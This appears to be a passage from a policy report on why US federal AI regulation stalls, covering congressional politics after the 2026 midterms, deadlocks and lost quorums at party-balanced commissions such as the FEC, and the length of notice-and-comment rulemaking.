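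Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, blames industry money. He argues that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them. In a post on X reported by Newsweek, he wrote that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". Industry money could explain why a bill is weak or why a committee chair is reluctant. It fits less well with the fact that some of the same executives were asking Congress for rules in September, though a company can sincerely want regulation and still lobby against each specific proposal.

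### The Take It Down Act

Congress can pass a law on AI when the subject is narrow. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. Its lead Senate sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, whose talks on frontier AI failed sixteen months later.

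The act avoided all three of the September disputes. It left state laws on such images in place, specified what platforms had to do and by when, and gave no one power over the release of a model. It also dealt with a harm that had already happened to people who could describe it to Congress, whereas supporters of a law against catastrophic risk have to persuade members before any catastrophe has happened.

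Even so, the act took two attempts. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, and the sponsors had to start again in January. Once the act became law, platforms had a year to set up their removal systems. Almost two years passed between the first bill and the removal duty taking full effect, even though hardly anyone in Congress opposed the measure. Some civil liberties groups opposed it, warning that people would use the 48-hour rule to take down lawful material.

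### After the November midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Any bill from 2025 or 2026 that has not become law by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress, is the last chance to pass these bills.

The defence bill is the most likely vehicle for AI legislation in that session. In September some senators tried to use it to exempt AI from antitrust law (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Such an exemption could let rival developers cooperate, perhaps on safety, without risking a collusion case. The House text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has whole divisions on water projects and forests, which shows that a must-pass bill can carry measures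 unrelated to defence. One of its AI provisions is a pilot programme for automated tools that protect the data in AI systems. The programme concerns the military's own technology and puts no duty on frontier developers.

It is uncertain how far the election gave Democrats a mandate on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the survey question combined the two, and many voters worry about data centres because of the effect on electricity bills. AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare article.

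AI has nevertheless become part of the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the new Senate majority. In a letter to both on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan ready on the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Schumer led an earlier Senate effort on AI in 2023, which ended in a policy roadmap rather than a law on frontier models. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a policy centre on AI and democracy, fault him for doing much of that work behind closed doors.

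Several Democrats also want a new committee. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, as Keith reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). Hickenlooper's letter suggested one too. Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan prefer a joint committee of both chambers. Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

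The choice affects the number of veto points. The atomic energy committee could send bills directly to the floor of each chamber, and both chambers worked from the same text, which removed much of the usual disagreement between them. Most select committees can only investigate and recommend. Such a panel could help Congress notice new dangers sooner, but its proposals would still have to get through the Commerce Committee and others. Cantwell, who had doubts about the September draft, is next in line to chair Commerce under a Democratic majority, so she may decide what replaces it.

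Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, while Republicans now need seven Democratic votes. To override a Trump veto, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House.

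## What happens when a party-balanced commission splits or loses its quorum?

If the next Congress passes a law on frontier AI, it may create a commission to carry the law out. How often that commission can act will depend partly on how many seats it has and how many votes it needs.

Existing commissions follow two main designs. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, has six seats. One party may hold at most three, and important decisions take four votes. The FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, have five seats each. One party may hold up to three, so a full commission always has a majority.

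Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, and neither party wanted a body that the other could turn against it. Sitting commissioners still defend the even split on those grounds, arguing on the podcast Early Returns that it keeps anyone from using campaign finance enforcement as a weapon.

The table assumes that members vote with their party.

| Situation | Six seats, four votes needed | Five seats, simple majority |
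|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 3–3, no action | 3–2, action |
| One seat empty on the side that wants to act | 2–3, no action | 2–2, no action |
| President dismisses every member of the other party | Three members at most, no quorum | 3–0, action |

A five-seat commission can also stall if one seat stays empty. The FCC had two Democrats and two Republicans from January 2021 until September 2023, because the Senate would not confirm President Biden's first choice for the fifth seat. The Democrats could not restore the agency's net neutrality rules, which require equal treatment of internet traffic, until April 2024.

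### Deepfake campaign ads at the FEC

In May 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a rule on deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio of real people doing or saying things they never did. An existing statute barred candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent in ways that harm the opponent, and Public Citizen wanted the FEC to confirm that this ban covered deliberately deceptive AI in campaign ads.

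On 22 June the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines on whether to publish the petition and invite comments. The tie stopped the process before anyone had considered a rule. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, argued that the statute covers pretending to be an opponent's campaign but not lying about the opponent. Public Citizen filed a second petition in July with a fuller legal argument, and in August the commissioners voted unanimously to take comments.

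In September 2024, sixteen months after the first petition, the FEC declined to start a rulemaking and instead issued an interpretive rule, which states how an agency reads a law already in force. The FEC explained that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Each party held three seats and the decision required four votes, so members of both parties must have supported it.

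The interpretive rule did not cover most deepfakes. In June 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had released a video with apparently AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist. The campaign did not pretend to be Trump's, so the statute arguably did not cover the video. The ban also applies only to candidates and their agents, while independent groups pay for much of American campaign advertising.

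Whether this was a failure depends on what the FEC could lawfully have done. If Dickerson read the statute correctly, a broad rule on deepfakes needed an act of Congress, and courts might have struck down a rule passed by a clear majority of commissioners. The evidence of harm was also thin. Nieman Lab, citing the journalism institute Poynter, reported in November 2026 that campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that year's midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies they spent no more than about $62,000 in 2024. The commissioners faced Collingridge's dilemma, since they had to decide while there were still few AI-generated ads to judge by.

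Two years later, AI-generated ads were common. Groups affiliated with the Republicans placed about 90% of them, according to Nieman Lab. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and Fortune reported that more than 70% of them did not disclose it. The $187 million indicates how common the practice has become, but it is a poor measure of deception because some of the ads used AI only in place of stock footage.

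### How often the FEC deadlocks

Estimates of the deadlock rate depend on which cases or votes they include. The Congressional Research Service found deadlocks in about 13% of the enforcement cases that the FEC closed in 2008 and 2009. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, reported in *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017) that the share of substantive enforcement votes ending in a tie rose from 2.9% in 2006 to 30% in 2016. Ravel was arguing that the commission had stopped working, and a count that included routine votes would give a much lower figure. But no count can include the cases that commissioners never pressed because they expected a tie.

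Ties at the FEC also favour one side. Adav Noti of the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stronger enforcement, said in an NPR report (Connecticut Public, 2020) that Democratic commissioners had usually tried to enforce the law against both parties, while Republicans had generally opposed enforcing it against either. If that is right, the split is over whether to regulate at all, and the members who prefer inaction win every tie.

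A six-seat AI commission would run the same risk if one party came to oppose AI rules on principle. Both parties are now divided over AI, so the commission's votes might not follow party lines at first.

Congress could also decide in advance what a tie means. The US International Trade Commission has six seats, with at most three for one party, and rules on whether unfairly priced imports have injured an American industry. A tied vote counts as a finding of injury by statute. A similar rule for an AI commission could require extra safeguards for a model if the members split evenly on whether it was dangerous. A deadlock would then burden the developer rather than the public. But three members of one party could impose these safeguards with no support from the other, which the four-vote rule exists to prevent.

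### Without a quorum

The FEC could not enforce even its narrow reading of the law in the 2026 campaign because it lacked a quorum. Trump had dismissed Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic commissioner, and Dickerson's departure on 30 April 2025 left three members, one short of the four required. Another Republican, Trey Trainor, resigned in October, which left only two members, both Democrats. The dates come from the FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), which the agency's lawyers filed in April after a Democratic group sued over the FEC's delay in handling a complaint. The lawyers told the court that the FEC could not defend the case, because that also takes four votes.

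The FEC's staff still review campaign finance reports, accept complaints and recommend what to do about them, as Shana Broussard, the agency's chair, explained in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (2026). But the commission cannot resolve a case, write a rule or issue an advisory opinion, which is the formal guidance campaigns ask for when the law is unclear. In July 2026 Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the FEC for help with AI chatbots, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). The agency could not write a rule in response.

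Published counts of the FEC's backlog range from 154 cases to more than 300, mainly because they refer to different dates. The agency's quarterly reports give a consistent series.

| End of quarter | Open enforcement cases | Staff reports awaiting a vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 154 | 63 |
| September 2025 | 190 | 82 |
| December 2025 | 195 | 102 |
| March 2026 | 253 | 137 |
| June 2026 | 307 | 157 |

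The agency counted most of the staff reports some weeks after the quarter ended, so the last column runs slightly ahead of the middle one.

Broussard put the caseload at 161 in April 2025, just before the quorum lapsed, according to Campaigns & Elections' *New Chair Takes Over a Paralyzed Federal Election Commission*. In March 2026, Broussard gave figures of 190 for December and 195 for "now", as quoted in NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). But the FEC's *Status of Enforcement 4th Qtr 2025* (2025) gives 190 as the total for the end of September, and its *Status of Enforcement First Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 195 for the end of December. Public Citizen's *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences* (2026) reported that the backlog had doubled from 154 to 307. The first figure is for June 2025, the date of the FEC's *Status of Enforcement 3rd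 Qtr 2025* (2025), and the second is for June 2026. Public Citizen also called 307 an all-time record, but the FEC had 452 cases pending in 2021.

The caseload grew almost entirely because new cases arrived and none were closed. In the nine months to June 2026, the FEC received 119 cases and closed none, according to its *Status of Enforcement 3rd Qtr 2026* (2026). Adding those 119 to the earlier 190 gives 309, close to the reported 307. If complaints kept coming at about 55 a quarter, the total would have been near 400 by early December.

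The FEC has five years to seek a civil penalty, so old cases also expire. Its list of cases nearing that limit, apparently those within 18 months of it, grew from 46 in September 2025 to 77 in the *Status of Enforcement 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and 95 in June. News reports refer to these 95 cases as "nearly a third."

It is harder to tell whether campaigns broke the law more often. Weintraub told NOTUS, for *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), that the paralysis "makes following the law optional". Brad Smith, a former Republican chair, replied that no decent lawyer would advise a client to violate the law because the quorum was missing. The 119 complaints in nine months are not a surge, since the FEC received 165 in all of fiscal year 2024, also an election year. But complaints don't settle the question, because they are allegations by rivals and watchdogs,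 who may not bother to file when nobody can act. If Smith is even partly right, existing rules keep some of their force when a commission shuts down, which is a reason for an AI commission to adopt its basic rules early.

The FEC has recovered from losing its quorum before, after lapses of 266 days in 2019 and 2020 and 159 days later in 2020. In 2021, during a first term as chair, Broussard cut the resulting backlog of more than 450 cases by 60% within a year, according to the agency's biography, *Shana M. Broussard*. The current lapse is longer than those two combined. The FEC had 250 staff in January 2026, the fewest since 1990, while the number of transactions that campaigns report to it rose more than 11-fold between 2012 and 2024.

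Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. The Senate did not give them a hearing until 17 November, two weeks after the Republicans lost their majority. Greenwood reported in *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks* (2026) that former Republican commissioners had warned that a Democratic Senate might block the pair indefinitely. The Rules Committee approved them on a party-line vote on 1 December, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). The full Senate was due to vote on them and more than 100 other nominees on 7 December, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026).

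If the Senate confirms both, the FEC will have two Republicans and two Democrats. Because decisions require four votes, every decision will have to be unanimous, and a single resignation would leave the commission without a quorum again.

An AI commission could protect itself with a looser quorum. The FTC's rules define a quorum as a majority of the members in office, so two commissioners can run the agency, although two people may then decide for the whole country. Congress could instead let staff exercise some powers while seats are empty, such as ordering a developer to hand over test results, but it would have to put that in the statute. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, tried to keep working without such a provision. Shortly before two of its four members left, the board delegated its powers to a group of three, and the remaining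 two members decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) the Supreme Court held that they had lacked the authority to do so.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Eighteen days later, on 8 February, the FCC announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which bars most calls using artificial or prerecorded voices unless the recipient has agreed to them. The agency later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million.

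The FCC issued a declaratory ruling, which clarifies how existing law applies, instead of writing a new rule. It also had a head start, having asked for public comments on AI and robocalls in November 2023. The vote was unanimous, so the ruling would also have passed under the FEC's voting rules. The difference lay in the statutes and the subject. The FCC's statute, written 33 years earlier, used the broad word "artificial", and robocalls annoy voters of both parties. The FEC's statute was narrower, and the FEC would have been regulating the politicians who appoint and confirm its members.

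Acting under an old statute has limits. The FCC's ruling covers phone calls but not online videos. When the FCC moved in 2024 towards requiring labels on AI-generated political ads on radio and television, Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's Republican chair, objected that the subject belonged to the FEC. In June 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and a year later it held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretations of the 1991 act. A future AI commission could still use a broadly worded statute to act quickly, but companies would have a better chance of overturning its decisions in court.

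### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided that presidents may dismiss commissioners at will, which changed both designs. The case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any misconduct. In 1935, the Court had upheld the FTC's protection against such dismissals. Supporters of ending that protection argue that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, who answers to voters for how officials use it.

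Three justices dissented. Justice Elena Kagan had made much of the opposing case at the oral argument in December 2025. She argued that Congress gave these agencies wide powers to write rules and judge cases on the understanding that no single person would control them. If the agencies lost their independence but kept those powers, she argued, the president would have authority that Congress never meant to grant.

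The exception for the Federal Reserve would be hard to extend to an AI commission. In an earlier order, in May 2025, the Court called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first national banks, and an AI commission has no such history.

The statutory party limits still apply, but they only cap the number of seats one party may hold, and nothing requires a president to fill the rest. Trump's dismissals left the FTC with only Republican members, which complied with its limit of three from one party. At the FEC, however, a president who dismissed all the opposing members would have at most three votes, too few for the commission to act, so the power to remove members at will makes it easier for a president to shut the FEC down than to use it.

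Supporters of the ruling can fairly claim that it will make commissions faster. A new president used to wait, sometimes for a year or more, for terms to expire before gaining a majority. The president can now get one almost at once, and voters know whom to blame for what the commission does. If a president wanted strict AI rules, no holdover majority could block them. But the ruling speeds up only the commission's decisions, not the notice-and-comment procedure that follows.

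Critics expect rules to change with each president. This already happened with net neutrality rules, which the FCC adopted in 2015, repealed in 2017 and restored in 2024, each time by a 3–2 party vote, before an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Commissioners were widely thought to have protection from removal at the time, so *Slaughter* did not create the problem. It shortens the interval between reversals and removes the minority members who might have moderated a rule or published a dissent that a court could use. An AI developer has little reason to invest in complying with a safety rule that may last only one presidential term.

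The best evidence on how much minority members mattered is Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel's *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018). Feinstein and Hemel used campaign donation records to estimate the ideology of several hundred appointees, and found that those from the opposing party were usually close to that party's mainstream. Sceptics had argued that presidents could meet the party limits by appointing members of the other party who agreed with them, but this had become rare over the decades as conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans disappeared. The requirements did bring real disagreement into commissions, at least while presidents filled the seats and could not easily remove members.

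Congress can no longer protect members of an AI commission from dismissal, but it can still set the number of votes needed to act. If four of six votes were required, a president would need the support of at least one member from the other party. The president could dismiss a member who held out, but the Senate would have to confirm a replacement. In the FEC's case, a Senate controlled by the president's party took nine months just to hold a hearing.

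## How long does notice-and-comment rulemaking take, and is it the real bottleneck?

Even an AI commission with every seat filled and a clear majority would have to write most of its binding rules by notice and comment. For an important federal rule, that process takes two and a half to four years on average, depending on the estimate and its starting point. The comment period takes only a month or two of that.

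### Where the time goes

Agencies do much of the work on a rule before the public sees it. Staff gather data, consult the companies affected, choose among options and write a proposal explaining their reasons. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, they must also weigh its costs and benefits against those of the alternatives. For a duty to report AI incidents, staff could estimate how many hours each report would take, but they would have little evidence for valuing an early warning. Other laws require them to analyse the paperwork a rule creates and its effect on small businesses. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that these two long-standing requirements took more effort than the newer ones (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2009).

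Courts give agencies another reason to do the work early. Pierce (2012) explains in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that judges have thrown out rules because the proposal did not foreshadow the final version or left out a study the agency relied on. A careful agency therefore tries to have the rule nearly finished before it publishes the proposal.

The White House may then take up to 90 days to review the proposal, and up to 90 more to review the final rule, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which applies these stages to a possible licensing rule for AI models. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* puts the typical review at about two and a half months. The comment period falls between the two reviews and usually lasts 30 to 60 days. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum length for it, and *How Long Is Long Enough?* (2025)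 explains that a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *Vermont Yankee*, limits judges' power to demand more procedure than the act does.

After the comments close, staff must answer every significant point and often redo parts of the analysis. The final rule then usually takes effect after a 30-day wait, or 60 days for a "major" rule with large economic effects, according to GAO. Lawsuits can still overturn the rule, as they did with the FCC's net neutrality rules.

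### What the measurements show

GAO's auditors chose 16 major or otherwise significant rules at random from those that eight offices in four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The average rule took just over four years. The slowest, on the labelling of prescription drugs, took the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost 14. The table averages the stages that GAO reported for each rule. (For two rules, GAO's printed totals do not match the stages, so the totals here are sums of the stages.)

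| Agency | Years before the proposal | Years from proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| All 16 rules | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

In GAO's sample, about three-fifths of the rulemaking time passed before the public saw a proposal. The true share may be higher, because staff sometimes work on an issue for years before their agency officially opens a rulemaking. GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies or all rules, and with only four rules from each agency, one slow rule can change an average a lot. The agencies kept almost no records of staff time, so GAO could not work out how much delay each legal requirement caused.

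Later counts by Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, cover more rules and draw on two decades of the government's regulatory agendas. Its *Unsafe Delays* (2016) found that economically significant rules finished in 2015 had taken 3.4 years on average, and those finished in the first part of 2016 had taken 3.8. Its *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) put the long-run average at 2.4 years. Part of the rise is probably because agencies finish many old projects as a president leaves office. Public Citizen's *‘Midnight Rules’ Take Years to Cross the Finish Line* found that rules completed in those periods had been in development longer than average.

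The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median rulemaking time of only 13 months. The average can be much higher, because a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest rules take. In Cato's own data, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration finished only four rules in the period studied, and they took an average of a decade each.

White House review accounts for less of the delay than its critics often suppose. In *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (Legal Planet, 2016), Berkeley law professor Dan Farber combined the Public Citizen data with a study of review times and found that formal review took between 3% and 9% of the total time for economically significant rules. His figure leaves out informal talks with the White House and the time agencies spend preparing for review, which nobody has measured. The reviews changed 10 of the 12 rules that the White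 House examined in GAO's sample.

### Has procedure frozen rulemaking?

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), law professor Thomas McGarity made the classic case that procedure is to blame for slow rulemaking. He argued that courts, presidents and Congress had loaded so many analyses and reviews onto notice and comment that agencies were starting to avoid it and use less open methods, such as guidance. He compared the early 1960s, when the FTC took one to two years to get from a proposal to a final rule, with a later period when five years was common.

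A 2010 study by Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee of the University of Wisconsin tested the claim on 14,495 rules from across the federal government. Agencies finalized most of them well within two years of proposing them, according to law professor Cary Coglianese's *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). Rules that went through White House review tended to finish sooner, perhaps because agencies gave them more attention. However, review seemed to further slow a small group of rules that were already stuck for other reasons.

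*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covers every notice-and-comment rule that the Interior Department proposed from 1950 to 1990. Before 1976, the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them. From 1976 on, it finished only 65% within a year and needed about two years to reach 90%. Rulemaking slowed, but the department also issued over 50% more rules a year and completed almost the same share of its proposals, 88% compared with 89%. Only 17 rules in the four decades took five years or longer.

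Pierce replied that the Yackees had measured the wrong thing. Most rules are uncontroversial, and the complaint about delay concerns the hundred or so a year with large economic effects. The Yackees also counted only the time after a rule was proposed. Pierce pointed to a study of 90 air pollution rules on which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. If Interior's rules followed the same pattern, most would have taken six to eight years, though probably few of them needed as much preparation as an air pollution standard.

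The two camps disagree mainly because they looked at different rules. Suppose an agency starts 100 rules every year, of which 95 take one year and five take eight. A researcher who counts them all will find a median of one year and an average of 1.35. A lawyer who writes about the agency's most important fights will mostly see eight-year rules. Many people at the agency will also see a larger share of slow rules than the researcher does, because slow rules stay in progress longer. On any given day the agency is working on about 95 quick rules and 40 slow ones, so slow rules make up 5% of the rules it starts but 30% of those in progress.

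The measured length also depends on the starting point. If we time GAO's 16 rules from the proposal, as the Yackees did, eight were final within a year and ten within two. That is slower than Interior's record, as expected for a sample of important rules, but much closer to it than an average of four years suggests.

Neither method can count the rules that an agency abandoned before proposing them, and those might be the best evidence for McGarity's argument. The studies also don't establish why the slowest rules take so long. The cause may be procedure, difficult science, or opposition from powerful people, and Farber found no hard evidence on how much each matters. A binding rule on frontier models would face all three problems, so an agency should plan for something closer to GAO's four years than Cato's 13 months.

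### Three AI proposals that never became rules

Three federal agencies proposed AI rules in 2023 and 2024 but finalized none of them. None of the agencies lacked a quorum at the time, which makes it easier to see what else stopped the rules.

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted 3–2 to propose a rule on brokers and investment advisers that use predictive data analytics, meaning software that predicts or steers what investors do. A trading app might, for instance, learn which notifications make customers trade more, which earns the firm money but often loses money for the customer. Firms would have had to find such conflicts of interest and remove or neutralise them, not just disclose them. Comments closed in October 2023. Many commenters objected that the rule defined the technology broadly enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. By 2024 the SEC was planning to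 issue a second proposal instead of a final rule, but it had not done so when its Democratic chair, Gary Gensler, left in January 2025. The new Republican majority withdrew the proposal that June, along with 13 others.

A new majority could end the SEC's proposal only because the commission had not finished it in the 15 months after comments closed. In GAO's sample, the SEC took an average of seven months from proposal to final rule. The longer delay was most likely due to a problem of substance, since the comments showed that the first draft was too broad. The SEC's authority was also in doubt. In June 2024 an appeals court struck down its rules on private investment funds, which rested partly on the same section of the law.

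The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule came closest to the oversight that frontier models might need. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the department to collect reports from the developers of the most powerful models. In September 2024 it proposed quarterly reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or holding a very large computing cluster. The reports would have covered the company's plans, its safety tests and its protection of model weights. The comment period lasted 30 days. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule.

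The change of president ended this rulemaking too. The department had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. The law was still in force, so a willing administration could have gone ahead. Some critics thought it too old and too general to support a permanent reporting duty, but no court considered the question. Drafting took the department ten months, longer than any required step. By September 2024 it was probably too late anyway to protect a final rule from the next Congress, which can use a fast-track procedure to overturn rules issued in roughly the last five months of an outgoing administration.

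The FCC's proposal would have made radio and television stations ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content, and tell the audience if it did. The commissioners approved it 3–2 in July 2024, and the last comments were due on 19 September, less than seven weeks before the election. The Democratic majority could have voted on a final rule before January but did not. Brendan Carr, who had voted against the proposal and argued that the FCC lacked the power to adopt it, became chair when Trump took office.

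Here, a lack of authority may have mattered as much as the election. Carr doubted the FCC's power, and the FEC's chair had objected too. A final rule would have faced an immediate lawsuit with a doubtful outcome. Nobody outside the commission can say whether these legal doubts are why it held no vote.

In all three cases, the required comment period was short and ended before the new president took office. To finish a contentious rule within one presidential term, an agency has to start drafting almost as soon as the term begins. The SEC started early enough but then had to reconsider its draft.

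### *Loper Bright* and the ten-for-one order

For forty years, courts accepted any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended that deference in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

*Loper Bright* weakens agencies most when they rely on old statutes to regulate AI. If the Commerce Department had finished its rule, a court reviewing it would have asked whether the best reading of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed permanent quarterly reports from AI developers. The appeals court in the net neutrality case used this method, citing *Loper Bright*.

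The decision still allows Congress to give an agency discretion explicitly. If a law told an agency to define "serious AI incident", a court would check that the definition stayed within the law's limits and that the agency's reasoning was sound, but it would not choose a definition itself. Clear instructions also seem to make agencies faster. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) describes a study of the Interior Department in which the median time from statute to draft rule was just over a year when Congress had delegated narrowly, and many years when it had delegated broadly. Part of that gap may exist because Congress gives direct orders on subjects it already understands. Direct orders are also easier to enforce, because judges dismiss lawsuits over delay if Congress left the agency free to decide whether to regulate at all, according to the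 Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*.

*Loper Bright* might also make rules more stable. Under the earlier *Chevron* doctrine, an agency could adopt a different reasonable reading of the same statute under each new administration, as the FCC did with net neutrality. Once a court has settled the best reading, a new president cannot change it by appointing new commissioners.

President Trump's executive order of 31 January 2025 made new rules harder to start by requiring an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one it proposes. Repealing a rule normally requires notice and comment too, so one new AI rule could require ten other procedures unless the agency can use an exception. A new AI agency would have no old rules to repeal, so it would need the White House to exempt it or find the repeals elsewhere. The order exempts national security rules,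 and that exemption might cover a rule on AI-enabled cyberattacks or the theft of model weights.

In February 2025 another executive order brought independent agencies such as the SEC under White House review. The SEC had been the fastest agency in GAO's sample and the only one whose rules did not go through that review, though its rules may also have been simpler.

Economically significant rules fell from 129 in 2024 to 44 in 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats*. The ten-for-one order does not account for the whole drop, because agencies were rushing to finish rules in 2024, the last year of Biden's term, and new administrations usually start slowly.

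### Using AI to write rules and read comments

Some agencies are trying to shorten the process with AI. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to find regulations that no statute requires. The team hoped to eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had used the tool to review more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, but an employee told the paper that it made mistakes about the law.

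The Transportation Department went further. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft new rules and wanted a draft ready for White House review within 30 days. According to meeting notes, the department's top lawyer told staff that the rules did not have to be perfect and that "we want good enough". The department regulates the safety of aircraft, cars and pipelines, and some of its staff worried that errors in a rule could lead to injuries.

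In GAO's sample, the Transportation Department's rules took an average of a year and a half to prepare, and staff used that time to gather evidence, consult and settle disagreements as well as to write. A 30-day draft would therefore shorten only part of the process. AI can speed up some of the other work, particularly the analysis, but it cannot make a reluctant official agree. A court will also want to know the agency's actual reasons, and officials who did not work through the problem themselves may find it hard to defend reasons that a model wrote for them.

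Sorting comments is a more natural job for AI, because there can be so many. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of how well AI gives feedback on proposed rules, draws on 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies since 2016. The FCC received 30.6 million of them, while the National Institutes of Health received just 18 comments. Agencies already use software to group identical letters, and newer models can group comments by argument. *DOCKET* also used a small AI model to judge whether agencies had responded to clusters of similar comments. An agency would want to make a similar check before publishing a final rule.

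The risk is that the model misses a crucial comment. Agencies don't treat comments as votes, and one engineer's comment identifying a flaw in a test procedure should outweigh ten thousand form letters. The models that Epoch AI tested had a similar weakness in research tasks.

Comments also take less effort to produce with AI. In 2017 the FCC received about 22 million comments on net neutrality, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many were easy to spot because they used the same wording. A language model can word each fake comment differently, so agencies may need AI to review comments largely because people use it to write them.

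### The case for comments

Even critics of ossification defend the comment stage. McGarity told a Senate committee that it had the "great virtue" of letting affected members of the public take part directly in making policy. The comment stage also requires agencies to explain their decisions. In 1959 an Interior Department rule might address the public's views in one vague sentence. In 1986 the National Park Service answered comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park in nearly 6,000 words. Yackee and Yackee suggest that some of the extra time since the 1970s may have gone into better explanations.

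Only about a third of the individual duties in proposed rules survive to the final version, according to Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Comments don't account for all of these changes, since White House reviewers also change rules and agencies revise them on their own initiative. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of EPA rules, found that in rules proposed between 2010 and 2015, the duties that attracted the most comment were revised more often than others. In later rules the difference was small or reversed.

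*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that earlier research found businesses and other well-resourced commenters have a disproportionate effect on final rules. This is a particular worry with AI because the companies know far more about their models than the agency does. But the agency needs that knowledge, and without public comments, companies would probably share it in private meetings, where rivals and critics couldn't dispute it.

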